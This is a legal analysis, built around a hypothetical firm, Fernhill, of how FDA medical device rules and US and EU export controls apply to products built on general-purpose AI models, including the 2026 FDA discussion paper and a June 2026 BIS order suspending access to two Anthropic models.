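American device law also starts from what a maker intends, but the FDA can use much more than the maker's own statements to prove that intent. The law is more lenient than Europe's in one respect, because Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors. A version of Fernhill's symptom checker that would be a device in Europe could fall outside American device law if Fernhill sells it only to doctors and designs it to fit the exemption.

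The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the definition of a device from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article, or a component of one, "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition also covers articles intended to affect the structure or a function of the body. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software function from this definition, including some that support clinical decisions and some that encourage a healthy lifestyle. These exclusions apply to individual functions, so one product can contain some that are devices and others that are not.

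### How the FDA proves intended use

The regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, refers to a firm's "objective intent". In the Federal Register, the FDA describes how a judge explained this to the jury in a case about a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense and potpourri. The jury had to decide what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, based on all the relevant information. The products were labeled "not for human consumption", but the sellers knew that customers bought them to use as drugs, and the jury convicted.

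A health chatbot's disclaimer is evidence of its intended use, but it is not conclusive. It helps the firm if the product and its marketing are consistent with the disclaimer.

The FDA can treat a product's design as evidence of its intended use, as when a stent's size suits a different use from the one its maker declares. A general-purpose model has no feature that points to a particular use in this way, so the FDA's example of locked software is a closer comparison. A maker may include a device function in its software but lock it, and the FDA may then leave that function out of its review. The maker must get any necessary clearance or approval before unlocking it. A general-purpose model's medical abilities have no such lock, since anyone can use them by typing a question. Trained refusals and filters are the nearest equivalent, but they are less reliable.

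The FDA does not treat extra safety warnings to health care providers about an unapproved use of a medicine as evidence that the firm intends that use. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's message telling users with chest pain to call an ambulance should not count as evidence that the developer intends a medical use, even though it could suggest that the developer expects people to ask about symptoms. However, the FDA's example does not cover messages to consumers.

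In August 2021, the FDA finished revising how the regulation treats a manufacturer's knowledge of other uses of its device. Under the old text, a manufacturer that knew of another use had to provide adequate labelling for it. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, this seemed to make manufacturers responsible for unapproved uses merely because they knew about them. The FDA proposed removing the provision in 2015 and issued a rule in 2017, but that rule's changes never took effect.

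Under the current eCFR text, the rule that a firm's knowledge of a use does not by itself establish intended use covers only health care providers' use of devices already lawfully on the market. It does not cover a general assistant that answers consumers' questions and has never been regulated as a device, so the FDA could in principle rely on the developer's knowledge that people ask about their symptoms.

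A developer's knowledge that people will ask its general assistant medical questions would, by itself, be fairly weak evidence of a medical intended use. In the surgeons' gloves case, the only customer bought the gloves solely for medical use. A general assistant has many other uses, and its developer can expect medical questions without designing or selling it to answer them.

Intended use can also change as a product passes from one firm to another. Under the regulation, a distributor or seller that intends a different use from its supplier's has to provide labelling for the new use. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a summary for its advisory committee, describes a similar division in AI, where developers do not generally intend current foundation models (the FDA's term for general-purpose models) as devices, but other firms may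 adapt them into products that are devices. If Fernhill turns such a model into a symptom checker, the device is Fernhill's product, and Fernhill has to comply with the device requirements.

### Decision support for doctors

The exemption for clinical decision support has four criteria, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. The maker must intend the software function:

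1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
3. to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition; and
4. to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

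A function has to meet all four criteria. If it does, it can do more than European law would allow without a CE mark. The FDA's examples of functions that satisfy the third criterion include warnings about drug interactions, which made the software in *Snitem* a device, and a ranked list of treatments for a patient with an irregular heartbeat.

The first criterion is a particular problem for wrappers because many general-purpose models accept images. The FDA counts a photograph as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for that purpose. A doctor can type "red, scaly rash on both elbows" into an exempt product, but a function that invites doctors to upload a picture of the rash would make Fernhill's product a device in that respect. Numbers can cause the same problem, because a single blood glucose result is medical information but repeated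 readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Fernhill should remove the image button and tell the model not to interpret streams of readings.

The third criterion caused the most debate in 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. Under the revised guidance, a function that provides a specific diagnostic or treatment output still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise qualifies. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls this position "a bit confusing". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

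This policy helps Fernhill because a language model may give five possible diagnoses for one patient and a single diagnosis for the next. The FDA accepts software that names one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the agency could reverse this enforcement policy without a new law. Fernhill also needs a model that can identify when only one diagnosis is reasonable, because a model that names one disease when three are plausible does not fit the FDA's example.

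Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the enforcement policy, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA makes the same distinction between chronic back pain and acute back pain after an injury.

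For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed the software, what data it relied on and how the software performed in clinical studies. Fernhill can describe its prompt and document collection, but it knows little about the model's training data. Even the model's developer may not know enough, because the datasets behind generative models are often so large that, as the FDA noted in 2024, their developers cannot know everything in them.

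The FDA accepts other approaches that let a professional review the basis for a recommendation. Fernhill's most promising option is probably to retrieve recognised clinical guidelines and show the passage each suggestion is based on. Fernhill would have to check that the passages support the suggestions, since a plausible citation to the wrong paragraph would make a doctor's review harder.

The exemption also has two statutory limits. It does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device. If the government finds that a particular function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, it can withdraw the exemption for that function after notice and a comment period.

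### Whether a model stays within the exemption

A wrapper maker can write a system prompt that follows these criteria, but the model's output may not follow the prompt. In March 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter published an experiment that tested this. Weissman described it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

The researchers wrote prompts in which a clinician entered the details of a case, asked for advice, and asked again as the patient's condition changed. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 one or more examples of answers that would keep a product outside the FDA's definition of a device. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times and calculated the proportion of outputs that met their criteria for device-like advice.

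Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies. In a case of probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. But both recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous catheter, which are steps more appropriate for a trained clinician.

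The experiment is good evidence that showing a model examples of acceptable answers does not reliably keep a product exempt. It is weaker evidence about current products, because both models are several generations old and a vendor can add filters that the researchers did not test. The FDA has also become more lenient since then, so some single recommendations that counted as device-like in 2025 might now benefit from its enforcement policy, although advice in emergencies would not.

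Device-like output also does not prove that a firm intends its product to be a device, because a model can fail to follow an instruction that the firm wrote in good faith. But if Fernhill tests its product, finds that the model regularly generates instructions for doctors on treating cardiac arrest, and sells it unchanged, an authority could treat the test results as evidence of what Fernhill knowingly offered.

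Fernhill could include a version of this experiment in its pre-release tests. Running 200 cases, half of them urgent, five times each would produce 1,000 answers for clinicians to grade. Some cases should have a doctor push for a definite answer, since the clinician in the original experiment also asked follow-up questions.

Weissman thinks regulators may need other approaches. One is better technical control over what a model will answer. Another is a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support not tied to a particular condition, although Weissman says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad scope. A third is to regulate advice to clinicians differently from advice to bystanders. A bystander at a cardiac arrest may benefit from being told to start chest compressions, even though the software giving that advice might count as a device.

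### Consumer products and the wellness exemption

The decision-support exemption covers only software for health care professionals, including nurses and pharmacists. The FDA considers software that gives the same kind of recommendation to patients or caregivers to be a device. Under the AI Act, by contrast, giving Fernhill's recruitment comparison tool to the jobseeker took it off the high-risk list. The difference makes sense because a jobseeker using the tool avoids the danger that an employer will act on its score, whereas a patient using a symptom checker has no doctor who might notice its mistake.

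A consumer product can instead rely on the general wellness exemption. The statute excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's January 2026 guidance covers claims about fitness, sleep, weight, stress and similar subjects. It also allows some claims that mention a disease, if it is well understood that a healthy lifestyle helps with that disease. For example, a firm may claim that its sleep tracker "may help living well with" anxiety, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder.

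The product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether it involves a technology, such as a laser, that may endanger people without specific controls. These questions suit physical products better than chatbots. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to ignore chest pain is neither invasive nor implanted, so whether it counts as low risk depends largely on how broadly the FDA reads the third question. In practice, the limit on intended use will probably exclude such a chatbot before that question arises.

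Under the guidance, a wellness product can tell users that seeing a professional may be helpful when a reading is outside the normal wellness range. It cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. An ordinary app can stay within these limits by showing one fixed message, but a chatbot must also stay within them when it answers follow-up questions such as "What could be causing it?"

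The table applies both exemptions to six functions Fernhill could build with the same model.

| Function | User | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses for a stable patient and shows the supporting guidelines | Doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Names one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable | Doctor | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
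| Assesses a photograph of a rash | Doctor | Device |
| Predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Doctor | Device |
| Lists possible diagnoses from the user's symptoms | Patient | Device |
| Tracks sleep and suggests an earlier bedtime | Consumer | Not a device |

### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health assistant, in January 2026. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, OpenAI promises that the product will help people clarify medical concepts, understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. Users can upload their health records. OpenAI states that the product should support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

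Martin and Peile argue that the assistant is a device anyway, because the FDA can look beyond the marketing. People will predictably use the assistant to avoid paying for a doctor's appointment about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI does not build in safeguards against this, they argue, that omission is a design feature and shows that diagnosis is an intended use.

They are right that the disclaimer does not decide the matter, but a missing safeguard is weaker evidence of intended use than they suggest. The stent's size indicates one undeclared use, whereas a chatbot without a filter is open to every use, including explaining a word in a doctor's letter. If a missing filter were enough, almost any general assistant would be a device in the United States, whatever its developer said about it.

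The functions OpenAI promotes are better evidence of intended use than its disclaimer. Clarifying a medical concept is general education, and suggesting a walk after dinner fits the wellness exemption. Helping a user understand test results is harder to classify. The assistant might only explain what a potassium test measures. But if it combines the result with the user's uploaded records and names a probable disease, it is doing something close to diagnosis for a patient, so the decision-support exemption does not apply. An investigator would therefore learn more from testing the assistant with abnormal results than from reading the disclaimer.

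The evidence Martin and Peile present gives the FDA an arguable case about test results and a much weaker one about the assistant as a whole. Their statement that the agency "should be obligated" to act is a policy proposal, because the FDA generally considers risk when deciding whether to enforce the rules and has separate policies of not enforcing them for some low-risk device software.

Martin and Peile contrast ChatGPT Health with chatbots directly tied to a regulated insurer or health care provider, such as Amazon's Health AI. Such a tie may help patients reach a doctor faster, and may also trigger other health laws. Whether each function counts as a medical device still depends on its purpose and on whether its advice goes to a professional or straight to the patient.

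### The August 2026 discussion paper

In its 2024 summary, the FDA wrote that a generative model's ability to handle new and diverse tasks can make the limits of a device's output uncertain. If the maker does not control this uncertainty well enough, the FDA may have difficulty "confirming the bounds of a device's intended use", which makes it hard to put the device in a risk class and decide which requirements apply.

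On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate such products. On its page about the paper, the agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change of policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to use the approaches discussed.

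The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes assessing risk along two axes. The first is how independently a function acts, which ranges from providing information that does not direct the user, to providing information that directs an action, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that each function would be assessed separately.

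Fernhill's checker could therefore have several levels of risk. Explaining what a migraine is would rank low on both axes. Telling someone with a sudden severe headache to stay at home would direct an action, and a mistake could be fatal. An agent that cancelled the person's hospital appointment on its own would rank higher still for independence. Rating each function separately is more informative than giving the whole product one label, but someone has to identify the functions first, and a chatbot with one text box may have no obvious boundary between them.

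To evaluate a device before sale, the FDA suggests a "competency assessment", which the agency compares broadly with the way doctors train and take examinations. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks outside clinical care and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists several possible methods for the second stage:

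- running the device on past inputs from real patients;
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it;
- conversations with people playing patients from a standard script;
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases; and
- a prospective clinical study, which the FDA does not suggest for every device.

This approach suits a general-purpose model better than testing every permitted question, which would be impossible. It resembles Weissman's idea of authorising generalised decision support. The comparison with doctors is limited because examiners have long experience of what a passing grade implies about a doctor's other abilities, but know much less about whether a model that handles 500 test cases well will also handle an oddly worded question about a rare disease. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if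 the maker monitored the device closely afterwards.

Under another proposal, a developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about its foundation model, and a device maker could refer to that file in its own application with the developer's permission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions model cards, short technical descriptions of models, as one possible form for the information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

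Such a file could help Fernhill, which lacks information about the model's training, because the FDA could see details that the developer would not give a small customer. But a voluntary scheme gives Fernhill no right to a file, and a developer that earns little from medical products may not prepare one. The file would also need regular updates. Hall Render notes that a third-party model can affect when a product refuses a request, how it formats its answers and which version is running. Any of these could change a symptom checker even if Fernhill's prompt stayed the same. The FDA therefore asks how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to such changes.

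As Covington points out, the paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, which is the most important question for classification. The FDA accepts that some health products using generative AI may not be the focus of its oversight, and that some agents may be devices while others are not, but it does not explain how to tell which are devices. Covington also finds no explanation of how the two axes relate to the existing three risk classes, or how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require. A firm could place its product precisely on both axes and still not know whether it needed to apply to the FDA.

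The paper asks 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October 2026. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, individual decisions shaped its policy. For example, the FDA began accepting plans for pre-approved changes to AI devices as early as 2020, well before it had written guidance on them. The first few generative products to go through review may have a similar influence, so Fernhill should watch those decisions as well as the guidance.

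## Applying export controls to AI software and services

Export law depends less on the maker's intentions than device law does. A government may require a licence because of a product's technical characteristics, what its developer designed it for, or who will use it and for what. Fernhill could sell the same engineering assistant to two firms in the same country and need a licence for only one of the sales.

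In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations mainly cover dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Exporting includes sending software or technical information abroad as well as shipping goods. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

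BIS's Commerce Control List describes many items by their technical characteristics. One entry covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. An exporter can calculate TPP from a data sheet without knowing anything about the buyer.

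Other entries cover products "specially designed" for a purpose. Part 744 of the EAR adds controls based on the customer and the use, and these controls can apply even to products that no entry describes. BIS calls those products EAR99, and most of them need no licence for most destinations.

### "Specially designed", step by step

The definition is in section 772.1 of the EAR. An exporter can apply it in four steps:

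1. Check whether the list entry uses the phrase. If it doesn't, the definition is irrelevant.
2. Ask whether development gave the product properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry.
3. Ask whether the product is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with an item on the control list or the separate US Munitions List.
4. If the answer to either question is yes, check whether one of six exclusions releases the product.

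The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain that step 2 is the entire test for a finished product or a material. According to the Bureau's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, software usually goes through step 3 and can use the exclusions.

One exclusion covers screws, springs and similar parts, so it doesn't help software firms. Another applies if the government has already issued a suitable classification. A third covers products equivalent to one in production for use with uncontrolled items. The last three depend on what the developer knew during development. They cover software made for both controlled and uncontrolled items, software made for uncontrolled or lightly controlled items, and general-purpose software made with no particular item in mind. The developer has to prove that one of these three applies using documents written at the time, such as design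 notes, marketing plans or contracts.

Fernhill's engineering assistant answers questions about materials and loads, and checks calculations. It runs in a browser, not in or with a listed machine, so step 3 probably doesn't catch it. Step 3 would catch a version that programmed a listed machine tool, but the exclusions could release that version if Fernhill had also developed it for ordinary machine tools.

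Developing software for general use is therefore a reason to release it from export controls, whereas breadth of use has the opposite effect under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act.

The definition of "specially designed" suits products developed over years better than products rewritten in an afternoon. Fernhill may have no design notes for a new system prompt, so it should write a dated page explaining what each version is for. Many software entries also cover programs "modified" for a controlled purpose, and the definition doesn't settle whether a system prompt modifies a program.

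### End uses, end users and knowledge

Under sections 744.2 to 744.4, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles, with exceptions for some destinations. Section 744.21 covers military uses and users in a few countries, including China and Russia. For Russia it applies to everything subject to the EAR, but for China only to the items in a supplement. A "military end user" can be a national police force or a company whose work supports military uses.

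The Entity List names particular companies, institutes and people, and many of its entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, even ordinary ones. Section 744.6 is especially relevant to services because it covers the conduct of US persons, who may need a licence to support a weapons programme or a foreign military-intelligence agency even if they export nothing.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and an authority can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS tells firms not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from mentioning what they plan to do. But if there are no warning signs ("red flags") and no specific rule requires checks, a firm can generally rely on what the customer says.

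One of these red flags is a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated equipment. This red flag works badly for a general assistant, because a bakery has good reasons to buy one. Fernhill would learn more from a support request about missile casings than from the order form.

A seller can face civil penalties for a violation it didn't know about, because civil liability under the EAR doesn't generally require knowledge. Compute Law Blog gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation.

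### Model weights and training

In January 2025 BIS tried to control advanced models by listing them. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) created an entry, 4E091, for the weights (trained parameters) of models above a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models with openly published weights were exempt. The entry applied regardless of how the exporter or customer intended to use the model.

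This rule would have had little effect on Fernhill, because the maker of a wrapper rents access to a model and never holds its weights. The rule targeted developers storing weights abroad and thieves who might copy them there.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce it. Since November 2023, an older end-user rule in Part 744 had required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever the chips were delivered. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of that requirement into its own worldwide framework. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters were therefore unsure whether BIS had suspended the older requirement too. BIS confirmed a year later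 that it still applied.

On the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models. An exporter may need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if it knows the company will use them to train a model for a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that already has the chips may need a licence before switching them to such work, and a US person who helps with the training may need one too.

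The statement applied existing parts of Part 744 and did not create a category of dangerous models. Two training runs could produce identical weights even though only one of them required a licence. This makes sense if the concern is who gets the model, but the approach depends on someone in the supply chain knowing what the customer plans to do with it.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. Any wrapper that relied on either model lost access to it that evening, whatever the wrapper was for.

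The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without a published rule. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discusses earlier such letters about chip exports. Exported chips physically leave the country, but it is harder to say what a company exports when a foreigner types a question into a model on the company's servers.

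BIS's earlier opinions made the order difficult to justify. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces them to 2009, when BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. In several opinions, BIS also concluded that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

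Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. He has raised the theory that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and identified no controlled items that their answers might help to develop. It adds that, on BIS's reading, the potential for access to such answers is not a "release".

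The essay has the better argument about this order. Rozenshtein's theory could justify a control on answers about making a controlled turbine blade, but it hardly explains why a foreign hospital could not use the same model to plan its staff rota. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always reached intangible technology, and that officials worried about a jailbreak would want to stop access first and argue about the details later. This is the best case for the government, but it supports a short emergency order better than a lasting rule.

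On 26 June the government let some US companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). By 1 July it had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Whether remote use counts as an export remains legally unsettled, so a firm that sells hosted AI abroad should be less confident than it was in 2025 that it never does.

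### Remote access to chips

The November 2026 rule again bases controls on customers and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24, which requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are for a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. The section also covers subsidiaries of those companies. It applies without proof of a military purpose, so it is much broader than the 2025 policy statement.

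"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator must add up the TPP of data centres that it has linked to work as one. The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, because BIS considers them less of a threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent a large cluster without a licence to recommend shoes, but would need one to train a chatbot.

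The rule also covers repurposing. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts selling significant computing power to Chinese ones, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", which is fair given the 2009 opinion.

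Fernhill doesn't run a data centre, but the rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so Fernhill's hosting company may want to know where Fernhill's larger customers are headquartered. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted entry 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights.

### The EU's catch-all clause and cyber-surveillance items

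The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, also combines a list with controls on use. Article 4, its catch-all clause, covers unlisted dual-use items. An exporter needs authorisation if a national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for a military use in an arms-embargoed country, or as a part for military goods exported without authorisation. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend the duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion.

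Article 4 differs from the American rules in who decides whether a licence is needed. Under Part 744, a firm with knowledge needs a licence even if BIS has never contacted it. Under Article 4, the firm reports what it knows and waits for an answer, which is easier for a small firm to follow. Article 4 also defines military use more narrowly, as incorporation into military items; use of production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such items; or use of unfinished products in a plant that makes them. An AI assistant that helps an engineer design a gun mount doesn't clearly fit any of these, although an authority might argue that it is analytical equipment.

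Article 5 applies to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Article 2(20) defines these as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Unlike the American rules, the regulation has no exclusions from "specially designed". Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development and design, but it need not be the product's only possible use.

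A general assistant doesn't meet this definition, even if a police force uses it to summarise thousands of intercepted messages. A wrapper that Fernhill built on the same model to summarise intercepted messages might meet it. An abusive agency can therefore get around the definition by buying the general product and writing the instructions itself. Article 4 won't usually prevent this, since repression isn't one of its listed uses.

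### One assistant and three customers

Suppose Fernhill opens a US office and sells its engineering assistant from there as a plain chat tool. Its first foreign customer is a bridge designer in Brazil, who uses the tool on Fernhill's server and never downloads it. No entry on the control list describes the assistant's engineering functions. Its encryption needs a separate check, which depends partly on the product's primary function. Fernhill probably needs no licence, but it should still check the customer's name against the government's lists.

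A US manufacturer of turbine blades then connects the same assistant to its library of production documents and gives engineers at its Brazilian plant access to it. Some of the documents contain listed technology. When an engineer asks how fast to cool a casting, the assistant answers from a passage in one of these documents. The manufacturer has exported technology to Brazil, and whether it needs a licence depends on the document and the destination. This is still an export if the assistant rewords the passage, as long as the answer contains the controlled information.

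*The United States Munitions List* in the eCFR includes firearms designed to track targets automatically, so the State Department's separate rules for military items would apply if the library also held drawings for one.

Telling the model to keep controlled passages from foreign users would be a weak safeguard, because those passages would already be in the prompt. The manufacturer should make the retrieval software check each user's authorisation before it searches, and should also find out where the model runs and who can see the prompts. The EAR do not treat properly encrypted transfers as exports, but the exception requires the data to stay encrypted until it reaches the intended recipient, and the text must be decrypted before a model can process it.

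The third order comes from a foreign military research institute on the Entity List. The institute wants the plain assistant, without any documents, which the bridge designer uses without a licence. If Fernhill sends a copy to run on the institute's own servers, it is exporting software to a listed user and will almost certainly need a licence, which BIS is unlikely to grant.

It is less clear whether the Entity List requirement applies to hosted access for the institute, because under BIS's older opinions Fernhill would export nothing by providing it. Fernhill's American staff could still break section 744.6 if the institute works on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. Fernhill should refuse the sale or ask BIS before agreeing to it, because the June 2026 order shows how quickly the government can change its position on remote use.

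### Whether customer checks are worth the cost

These three sales make a good case for end-use controls on general technology. A list entry broad enough to stop the research institute from getting the assistant would also stop the bridge designer. Part 744 can separate the two because it bases restrictions on the end use rather than on the model itself.

It can do so only if the seller knows who the customer is. Suppose Fernhill has 5,000 self-service customers and its screening software finds a possible name match for 2% of them. Checking those 100 matches at 20 minutes each would take one of its four employees about 33 hours. The screening would still miss a listed institute that ordered through a newly registered trading company. The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to go beyond name matching and look into a customer's direct and indirect ownership.

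Chip exporters can afford compliance costs more easily than sellers of monthly AI subscriptions because they can spread these costs over orders worth millions of dollars. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China, which include customer checks, safeguards on remote access and testing by an independent US laboratory.

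Export controls can work without physical chokepoints. Companies have long kept controlled drawings from unauthorised foreign staff, and the turbine-blade manufacturer can do the same with its document library. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that controls need such chokepoints because enforcement relies on tracking goods by serial number and similar means. Its argument is much stronger for a hosted model with millions of users, as Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality showed. Unlike a chip exporter, though, a hosting company can monitor accounts after the sale and cut off access.

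End-use controls work best when a list first reduces the number of transactions that need checking. The chip rules, for example, require customer checks only for powerful chips and large amounts of computing. No such list exists for wrappers, so in principle every small software exporter has to watch for the same prohibited users. If a model were dangerous in almost anyone's hands, checking customers would not be enough. It would then make more sense to list models by tested capabilities than by training compute.

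Fernhill can keep its costs down by screening names and countries at sign-up, keeping controlled documents out of the standard product, and selling to defence customers only under individually negotiated contracts.

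## Tests of any purpose, main purpose and sole purpose

End-use controls are based on what one customer will do with a product. Most other rules are based on the purposes of the product itself. A general assistant has dozens of purposes, so its legal status can depend on a rule's exact wording. Some rules apply if any of a product's purposes is on a list. Others apply only if the listed purpose is the main one, and some exemptions require the listed purpose to be the only one.

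Suppose Fernhill opens its office assistant to the public, adds an image generator and excludes no uses. The table gives the key words of several laws and the likely result for this product under each.

| Law | Key words | Purpose required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III, hiring | "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons" | Any | High-risk, under the Commission's draft |
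| AI Act, fraud exemption from the credit-scoring category | "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" | Not specified | Exempts fraud checks but not credit scoring |
| AI Act, biometric verification exemption | "the sole purpose of which is to confirm" a person's identity | Sole | Not available |
| AI Act, military exemption | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Sole | Not available |
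| AI Act, research exemption | "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Sole | Not available |
| EU export controls, cyber-surveillance | "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" | Main | Not covered |
| US export controls, encryption | "information storage or processing as a primary function" | Main | Probably covered |
| California, companion chatbots | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | None | Probably covered |
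| California, business exemption | "used only for customer service" or other listed tasks | Sole | Not available |
| Illinois, AI therapy | services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health | Any | Probably not covered unless Fernhill offers therapy |
| EU ban on intimate images | "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | None | Banned unless it has adequate safeguards |

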